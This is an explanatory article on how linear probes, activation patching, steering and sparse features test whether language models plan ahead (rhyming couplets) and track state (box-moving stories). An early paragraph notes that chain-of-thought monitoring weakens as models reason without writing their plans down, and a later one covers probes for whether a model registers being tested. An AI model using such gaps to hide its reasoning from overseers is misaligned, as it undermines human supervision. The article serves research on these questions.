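# Linear probes and natural language autoencoders as evidence that language models track plans and state across token positions

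## What would it mean for a language model to hold a plan or keep track of state?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every fragment that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, and the program runs again on the slightly longer passage. Models can write rhyming couplets this way, and they can often name the box an object is in after a passage describes several moves, though nothing in the procedure obviously requires them to settle how a sentence will end before starting it or to keep a record of where things stand in a story. Researchers have therefore searched the numbers a model computes while it processes text for information about words still to come and about the current state of a described situation. Two of their tools are *linear probes*, simple classifiers that learn to predict a property from those numbers, and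 *natural language autoencoders*, which translate the numbers into English and back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second tool.

Developers supervise models partly by reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This works less well as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes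 also improve it. A plan that exists only in a model's internal numbers may never appear in its chain of thought.

### How a transformer stores and fetches information

Models split text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A token's place in the sequence is its *token position*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

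A transformer runs a separate column of computation at each token position. The column starts from a list of numbers that represents the token and its place, and this list passes through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a large model. Each layer adds to the list and leaves what was there in the sum. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one position is an *activation*. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

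$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so all information that passes between positions goes through attention. Each layer contains many *attention heads*. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, selects which to use, and writes the result into the current stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions.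 If a model computes a rhyme at the line break after the first line of a verse, a head eight words later can read it from that position, even if nothing about the rhyme appears in the text in between.

This layout limits how a model can hold plans and track state. Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so an activation never changes once the model has computed it. If a story moves an object, the model cannot correct its earlier record of where the object was. It has to write a new record at a later position or resolve the conflict when a question comes up. A head in layer 20 reads the output of layer 19 at earlier positions, so a result that first forms in layer 40 is unavailable to layers 1 to 40 at every later position. Only the token the model wrote is fed back into the first layer.

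### Keeping track of state

*State tracking* means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes over the course of a text. For example, a story might begin with a key in the red box and a ring in the blue box. Ann then moves the key to the blue box and takes the ring out. A model completing "The blue box contains the" should produce "key". If it copied from the opening sentence, it would produce "ring", which is out of date.

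Kim and Schuster built a test that uses a longer version of this story, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. The first sentence describes the contents of seven boxes, and later sentences describe objects being added, removed, or moved between boxes. In one example, Box 1 starts with a peach, receives a watch, and then receives an apple from Box 0, so the full answer is all three objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses one to twelve of these operations per story. It separately scores the boxes that no operation affected, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description.

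A model could reach a correct answer by updating as it goes, so that after every sentence some activation would hold the contents of all the boxes. Or it could use attention to gather the relevant information from earlier sentences only once the question names a box. Tang and colleagues call the first method incremental tracking and the second non-incremental tracking. Only incremental tracking matches what people usually mean by keeping track, though a non-incremental model still ends up with the right contents for one box at the last position. The written answer is the same either way, so telling the two methods apart requires evidence from inside the model.

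### Planning forward and backward

State is what the text has already established, while a plan is about text still to come. In the usual example of a plan, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The finished couplet is compatible with two explanations. The model might have improvised: it started the line with hunger because a man who grabs a carrot is presumably hungry, and it attended back to the sound it had to match only at the last word, where it needed a noun that fit. Alternatively, the model might have formed a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, since the word goes with carrots and nearly rhymes with "grab it", and that representation might then have led it to write about a starving animal.

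*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model represents some property of a goal token at an earlier position. The property might be the word itself, such as "rabbit", or just its sound. In *backward planning*, the model uses that representation to generate the tokens between that position and the goal. Planning is implicit when the representation is in the activations and explicit when the model writes it out. The paper counts planning as successful when the representation helps cause the model to produce the goal token and the words in between make that token more likely.

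Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning causally in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given an input of $n$ tokens, a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at some position $n+k$ and to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits. They require $k>1$, which excludes the very next token.

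Maar and colleagues' definition counts a representation that merely encodes the rhyme as forward planning, and requires it to have a causal effect only for the planning to be successful. The stricter definition, which requires a causal effect for any planning, is safer because an activation can predict later text for reasons unrelated to a goal. Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

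A representation can meet the forward condition but fail the backward one. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may form a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But "is" comes next whatever the name of the capital, so the representation probably didn't affect the choice of "is". By contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun after it. A representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" meets both conditions within two words. Hanna and Ameisen use a similar example with verbs. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model needs "is" because the number to come is 1.

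Neither definition requires a model to deliberate. Maar and colleagues discuss a sceptical argument that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. They reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains plausible, and note that human speakers plan ahead as they talk even though their general planning abilities are limited. The sceptical argument also doesn't rule out planning under either definition, because both require a goal representation with certain effects and don't mention a search through alternatives.

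### Three grades of claim

The statement that a model "has" a plan or a record of state can mean things of very different strength:

- *Decodable*: an outside reader, such as a probe, can recover the information from an activation. For the carrot couplet, this would mean predicting "rabbit" from the activation at the line break. The model itself may make no use of the information.
- *Causally used*: changing the information in the activation changes what the model does next. Researchers test this by intervening, for instance with *activation patching*, which swaps in the matching activation from another run, or with *steering*, which adds a chosen vector.
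- *Working as a plan*: the representation causes the goal word and also shapes the words before it so that they lead there. If researchers replace "rabbit" with a different rhyme, "starving" should give way to something that suits the new ending.

The grade of working as a plan has no equivalent for state, because the contents of a box are not a goal. At most, an experiment can show that the model uses the state it tracks. For example, changing the model's record of the key being in the blue box should also change its answer about where the key is.

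In *Where's the Plan?*, a study of couplets, Ma and Rui (2026) similarly distinguish information that can be decoded from information the model causally uses. They say a position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe recovers the coming rhyme word substantially better from that position than from others. They reserve the term *causally active planning site* for a position where replacing the activation with one from a run headed for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme.

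Ma and Rui also explain how a position could pass the probe test but fail the causal one. The line break may pick up the sound of the first line's last word by attending strongly to it, even if no later computation uses the sound from that position. Their causal test scores only the rhyme at the end of the second line, so a positive result shows that the model uses the information at a position, but not whether it plans backward from the rhyme to choose the earlier words.

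### Why next-token training can reward preparation

During training, a model processes existing text and predicts the next token at each position. The *loss* is a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. An algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. It may seem odd that this process would produce anything like a plan.

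Part of the explanation is that people plan what they write. A poet chooses the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a good guess at the rhyme helps to predict the middle. In the accountant sentence, anticipating the noun helps to predict the article before it. In such cases, looking ahead improves the prediction of the very next token.

Information with no immediate use is harder to explain. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, observe that the total loss $\ell$ adds up the losses $\ell_j$ at all positions, and that attention lets the computation at one position affect the loss at every later one. If one pretends that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the shared parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

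$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ adjust each position to improve its own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ adjust it to improve later predictions, so training can reward a position for storing information that is useful only at a later position. Wu and colleagues call this *pre-caching*. They contrast it with a more modest explanation, *breadcrumbs*, in which the features most useful for the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

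To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained some models *myopically*, blocking the terms with $j>i$. In one artificial task, each position receives a random number $x$, and the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore needed for the next ten answers but not for the current one. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training computed it in advance and reached a loss of 0.0074. Myopic ones had a loss of 1.26, the same as a model that always outputs zero. So transformers do learn to pre-cache when the task requires it. Ordinary language requires it much less. For models as small as GPT-2, the results pointed to breadcrumbs, but pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

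Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another route, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training builds for one position also runs at others, even where it isn't needed. In one of their toy tasks, the model sees a stretch of random tokens and must then continue with whichever token has been most frequent. Knowing the most frequent token doesn't help the model predict the next one during the random stretch. Probes recovered that token's identity from the random stretch least well when training blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and better when it allowed either. Decodable information should therefore be interpreted with caution, because some of it may be present at a position only because the same computation runs everywhere.

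It is less clear how strongly training encourages backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that it is hard to learn, because a model must work out separately for each kind of context how to prepare for a goal, and that models first use up simpler ways of reducing their loss. They also point to *teacher forcing*, which means that in the first phase of training the next input is always the token from the real text, whatever the model predicted. A model that fails to predict "an" receives "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on text that it generated itself, so after a wrong "a" the model has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan.

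## What does a linear probe measure?

Researchers fit a linear probe after the model has been trained, without changing the model. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes the probe as reading activations "off the side of a forward pass", which is one run of the model over a text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. A probe's accuracy measures how well the property can be predicted from weighted sums of the activation's numbers alone.

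### Fitting a probe by hand

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the state of a lamp. The researcher writes several hundred short stories in which people switch a lamp on and off, runs the model on each, and saves the activation at one layer and one position, say layer 20 at the final full stop. The researcher labels each activation "on" or "off", according to how the story ends, and fits the function

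$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ has one row of weights per label, and $b$ has one constant per label. $Wh+b$ gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. An algorithm adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct label, often with a penalty on large weights. The last step is to test the probe on stories that played no part in the fitting.

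Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the first row of $W$ belong to "on", and suppose the fitting produced

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A new story gives $h = (1.5,\ 0.5)$. The score for "on" is $2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0.5 + 0 = 2.5$, and the score for "off" is $-1 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.5$. Since $e^{2.5} \approx 12.18$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, the probability of "on" is $12.18 / 13.83 \approx 0.881$. The story contributes $-\ln 0.881 \approx 0.13$ to the cross-entropy if the lamp is on and $-\ln 0.119 \approx 2.13$ if it is off.

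With two labels, the probe's output depends only on the difference between their scores, here $3h_1 - 2h_2 - 1.5$. The probe outputs "on" when this difference is positive, so the line $3h_1 - 2h_2 = 1.5$ divides the plane into an "on" side and an "off" side. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent two-label formula $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, $w = (3, -2)$ and $b = -1.5$. With thousands of dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface, and high accuracy means most "on" activations lie on one side of it and most "off" activations on the other.

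### Choices that change the score

Some researchers use a *multilayer* probe, which places a layer of hidden units between the activation and the output. Suppose two switches control the lamp, as on a staircase, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. The activation holds only the two switch positions, each as 0 or 1. No straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A multilayer probe can get all four right, but then the probe, rather than the model, computes the lamp's state from the switch positions.

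The main argument for linear probes is that they limit how much of the computation can happen in the probe. But a linear probe can still do some of it. If an activation stores the number of apples in each of two boxes, a linear regression can recover the total even if the model never added the two numbers.

It may seem surprising that weighted sums can pick out one item when an activation stores many. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain how this could work. They suppose that, up to a linear transformation, an activation is a sum $\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$, where $f_i$ is a vector for some content, such as "chef", $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as the object of the sentence, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u_j$ whose product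 with $r_j$ is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. Then

$$\sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

which recovers the content in role $j$ by a linear operation. In sentences such as "the actor will see the chef.", their linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object from the activation at the full stop with high accuracy in three language models. Representations built from their formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in those activations, so the account is incomplete but captures a good deal.

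A property may become readable only after several layers of computation, so researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer with the highest test score, that score can overstate how well the probe works, because it may be partly due to chance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* instead chooses the layer by *cross-validation*, which divides the data into parts and holds out each part in turn, fitting the probe on the rest and scoring it on the held-out part.

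Researchers must also decide whether to use the same probe at every position or fit a separate one for each. Ma and Rui, in the couplet study above, fit a separate probe for each combination of layer and position. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, fit one probe per layer for each nearby token they wanted to predict, such as the previous one, and applied it at every position. This let them train on 428,000 tokens of general text, but a shared probe works only where the model stores the information in the same form. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces of a name as it forms a representation of the whole. The drop alone could also mean that the model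 stores the pieces in a different form at those positions.

If variants of the same story about a lamp appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by recognising the story, so the test set needs different stories. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) keeps all trials based on the same passage in the same split in one experiment, and draws training and test sentences from separate pools in another.

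The wording of the examples can dominate the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined measurements of whether models internally register that someone is testing them. These measurements subtract the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then score how well the difference separates new prompts. Noël crossed six wordings of the test prompts with six of the ordinary ones, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between score and model size ranged from about −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, and differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Noël's method doesn't train a classifier, but trained probes also depend on how their examples are worded, so results from a single template deserve some suspicion.

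### What to compare the score with

If the lamp is on in 80% of the test stories, a classifier that always predicts "on" is 80% accurate. This accuracy is the *majority baseline*. When the label is a word, a probe can gain accuracy by favouring common words, so Ma and Rui compare their probe with a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

A further comparison applies the same classifier to the raw input, either the words themselves or their *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In the lamp stories, the last "on" or "off" in the text may be enough to predict the lamp's state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran such a comparison on Pythia-160m, a small open model, using linear regressions to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations averaged over the tokens of their names. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$, the share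 of variance predicted, of about 0.45, and passing them through layers with random weights reduced this only to about 0.38. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model does add geographical structure, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The same work turns the random network into a significance test. Researchers fit the probe to the trained model and to $B$ copies with random weights, and compute

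$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Probes trained on BERT, an early transformer language model, could tell whether a film review was positive better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Layers with random weights scramble the words of a review but keep much of the information about them.

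Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that the probe may simply memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which still uses their method, gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb just by recognising the word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 tags as the real task and kept it fixed in every context. The model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined

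$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, with these results for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

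The large multilayer probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, and its control score shows that it could have learned almost any labelling of familiar words. It also mislabelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined a cue for names with a cue for a final "s".

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to access there.

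*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the ideal way to solve one is pure memorisation. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control tag never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy, and it depends less on the probe's settings than accuracy alone does.

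More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link between labels and individual activations. The paper scores probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. A probe for plans or state across positions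 needs a similar control, because plans and state also tend to change as a text goes on.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe can pass these controls and still find information that the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense examples, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed all the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present. For a network that adds up word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% when the training examples were all in the past tense and 82.4% when their tense varied, against 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sets had none of the relevant words in common, so memorising those words doesn't explain the result.

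Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy for this type of network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, but this lower accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. In an artificial version, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. These were older networks, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to linear probes on current models, but those probes can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Circuit sharing, described in the previous section, is one way a transformer could come to hold information in places where that information isn't useful.

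Attention can also bring information to a position without that information determining the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assign "apple" to one key and, after hundreds of filler tokens, "banana" to another, and then ask for the first. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong item, a linear probe on the final-layer activation that produced the wrong answer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

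A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning, and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32. But each kind of problem came from a different dataset, and a probe for the dataset was also 100% accurate. After they removed everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Because the datasets matched the reasoning types exactly, this would also have removed any real signal of reasoning type. The result is therefore weaker than the title suggests, since it shows that the original 100% was uninformative but not that the model lacks a representation of reasoning type.

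Much of what a probe reads may have no effect on the model, even when the probe's direction does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how strongly they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own output the most.

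The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output also varies between models and layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that broader categories are linearly decodable in all four models it tests, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it identifies often have little effect on the words the model predicts. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scores 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Intervention has its largest effect at layer 5, so the probe's scores don't show where the model uses the information.

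### Why a low score does not prove absence

A linear probe may fail because the information is present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as in the staircase example. Hewitt and Liang found a possible case in grammar, where probes had to identify which word each word depends on. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%, but the multilayer probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from ELMo. A probe may also fail because it has too few examples, the information is at another layer, or the model spreads the information over several positions, so that each activation contains only part of it.

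Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activations that affected a network's answer even though probes could decode little from them. They trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, to count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count only weakly from the patches that contained objects. Yet when Huang and Chang moved such an activation from an image with two objects into the matching place in an image with one, the network's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer. A researcher who relied on probes to find the activations that affect the answer would therefore have looked in the wrong layers. The images were simple arrangements of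 black shapes, and the middle-layer patches may have held information used to compute the count rather than the count itself.

### What probes are good for

None of this makes a successful probe worthless. If $V$ is the property, $H$ the activation and $f(H)$ the probe's output, then

$$I(V;H) \ge I(V;f(H))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A probe can't create information about new examples, so its success on them sets a minimum for how much the activation contains. Karim and colleagues use this to argue that when a probe's output carries more information about the right answer than the model's own does, the model must be failing to use something it has. Ravichander and colleagues likewise accept probes as evidence of what a representation contains, however it got there.

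Probes also have error rates that anyone can check. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth classifier by Bürger and colleagues that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and was 94% accurate on test statements. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), binary probes on two small models were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all the other concepts, which is good evidence that they weren't responding to some general feature of the text. Such error rates hold only for text like the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that earlier truth probes failed on simple negations, so it prioritizes tests on unfamiliar kinds of data.

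Most probes also need little data and compute. Ma and Rui trained theirs on 1,000 couplets, and several of the controls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* need one extra run of the model or less. The compute required rises with the number of labels. Feucht and colleagues' probes, which chose among every token in the vocabulary, took six to eight hours each on one graphics processor. That is still fast enough to scan many layers and positions before turning to interventions. In Chameleon-7B, a probe restricted to one direction in the activations narrowed the search to roughly the first half of the layers, but interventions were needed to single out layer 5.

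## How can researchers test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activation that holds it during a forward pass and check whether the output changes. They don't change the model's parameters.

### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* is the crudest method. Zero ablation replaces an activation, or the output of one attention head, with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. If the model then does worse, it was using something in what was replaced, but it is hard to tell what. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also record that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and ablation may disrupt any of this information.

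Activation patching lets researchers choose which information to change. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which uses two prompts and three forward passes. The model first processes a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" normally. In the third pass, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The swap doesn't change the language or format, because the two prompts share them.

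The result of a swap can depend on its direction. *Denoising* copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* does the reverse, and tests whether the original activation was necessary. If a model needs both components A and B to answer correctly, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking either one makes the answer wrong. If one working component is enough, restoring either one corrects the answer, but breaking only one does nothing. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss both components.

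Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the effect by the *logit difference*, the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, before softmax. It shows shifts too small to change the top answer. But it can change because the patch damaged the model and lowered the score of whichever answer was ahead, so they advise checking each answer's score separately.

### One experiment and its possible outcomes

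Suppose a probe recovers the upcoming profession from the layer-20 activation at "is" in sentences like the accountant example. The model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" and "Someone who studies living organisms is" with "a biologist". The researcher copies the layer-20 activation at "is" from the accountant run into the biologist run and lets the model continue.

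| Continuation after the patch | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| "an accountant" | The activation can change both the article and the noun, as a plan would. It might also hold "an" and the topic of finance as separate items. |
| "an ecologist" | The patch changed the article. The model probably took the topic from the original words and found a noun to suit "an". |
| "a bookkeeper" | The activation affects the later noun, but there is no sign that it affects the article. |
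| "a biologist", with a higher score for "an" | The activation has some effect, and other parts of the model outweigh it. |
| "a biologist", with the same scores | The model may not use this activation for the choice, or it may have the information elsewhere too. |
| Unrelated or broken text | The patch disrupted the model, so the result says little about a plan. |

If the patched model writes "an accountant", the patch may have directly changed only the article, since "an" by itself rules out "biologist". To check, the researcher should also give the unpatched model the biologist prompt with "an" already added and see which noun it writes. A source prompt about a plumber makes a good comparison, because that patch should change the noun and leave "a" in place. At the last layer, the model converts the activation at "is" into its next word, so patching there will produce "an" whether or not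 the model ever represented an accountant.

### Following a route through chosen heads

An ordinary patch can affect everything the model computes afterwards. *Path patching* limits the change to a chosen route. It can show whether a component affects the output only through a second component, or affects it directly while the second just amplifies the signal.

Ma and Rui used path patching on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to follow rhyme information from the last word of a couplet's first line to the line break. They first ran the original prompt, replacing only the activation at the rhyme word with one from a prompt with a different rhyme, and saved the outputs of certain attention heads at the line break. Then they reran the original prompt, changing only those heads' outputs at the line break to the saved ones. Any change in the next line's rhyme must have come through those heads.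 When they patched five heads, 57% of completions took the other rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the line break's whole residual stream at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough.

### Steering and sparse features

Steering adds a vector instead of replacing an activation. A common choice is a difference of averages. To push a model from rhyme $s$ to rhyme $t$ at layer $l$ and position $i$, Ma and Rui compute

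$$v_{l,i} = \bar h_{l,i}^{(t)} - \bar h_{l,i}^{(s)}, \qquad h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i} + \alpha\, v_{l,i}$$

where $\bar h^{(t)}$ is the average activation over prompts with rhyme $t$, $\bar h^{(s)}$ is the same for $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Averaging over 100 prompts per rhyme removes much of what is peculiar to each prompt, but keeps anything that differs consistently between the two groups. With $\alpha = 1$, the addition moves the average $s$ activation exactly onto the average $t$ activation. Ma and Rui used 1.5, which overshoots by half.

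A finer method edits individual *features*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features out of a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A *transcoder* uses sparse features to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. An *attribution graph*, which Hanna and Ameisen call a feature circuit, connects the input tokens, the active features and the output scores. The weight on each connection is the amount by which one node directly raises another. The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

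Researchers can use a graph to choose which features to intervene on. Hanna and Ameisen set features for the planned word to zero on examples where the model had succeeded, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. When they did the same with random active features, zeroing occasionally hurt performance too, but boosting didn't improve it. The improvement from boosting the planning features is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses them than the harm from zeroing them.

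### What a positive result leaves open

Replacing a whole activation changes much besides the supposed plan. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured how much else an activation can contain in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. If Mary and John go out and John gives the object, the right answer is "Mary". Fifteen sparse features that responded selectively to particular names accounted for 31% of the variance in the activation at the last position, while the full set of features accounted for 99.7%.

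Matched prompts that differ in a single property reduce this problem. Ma and Rui also tried replacing activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely, if ever, produced the target rhyme, so disruption alone doesn't explain their results. These controls can't rule out the effect of some other difference between the paired prompts, such as their topic, so it helps to use several pairs.

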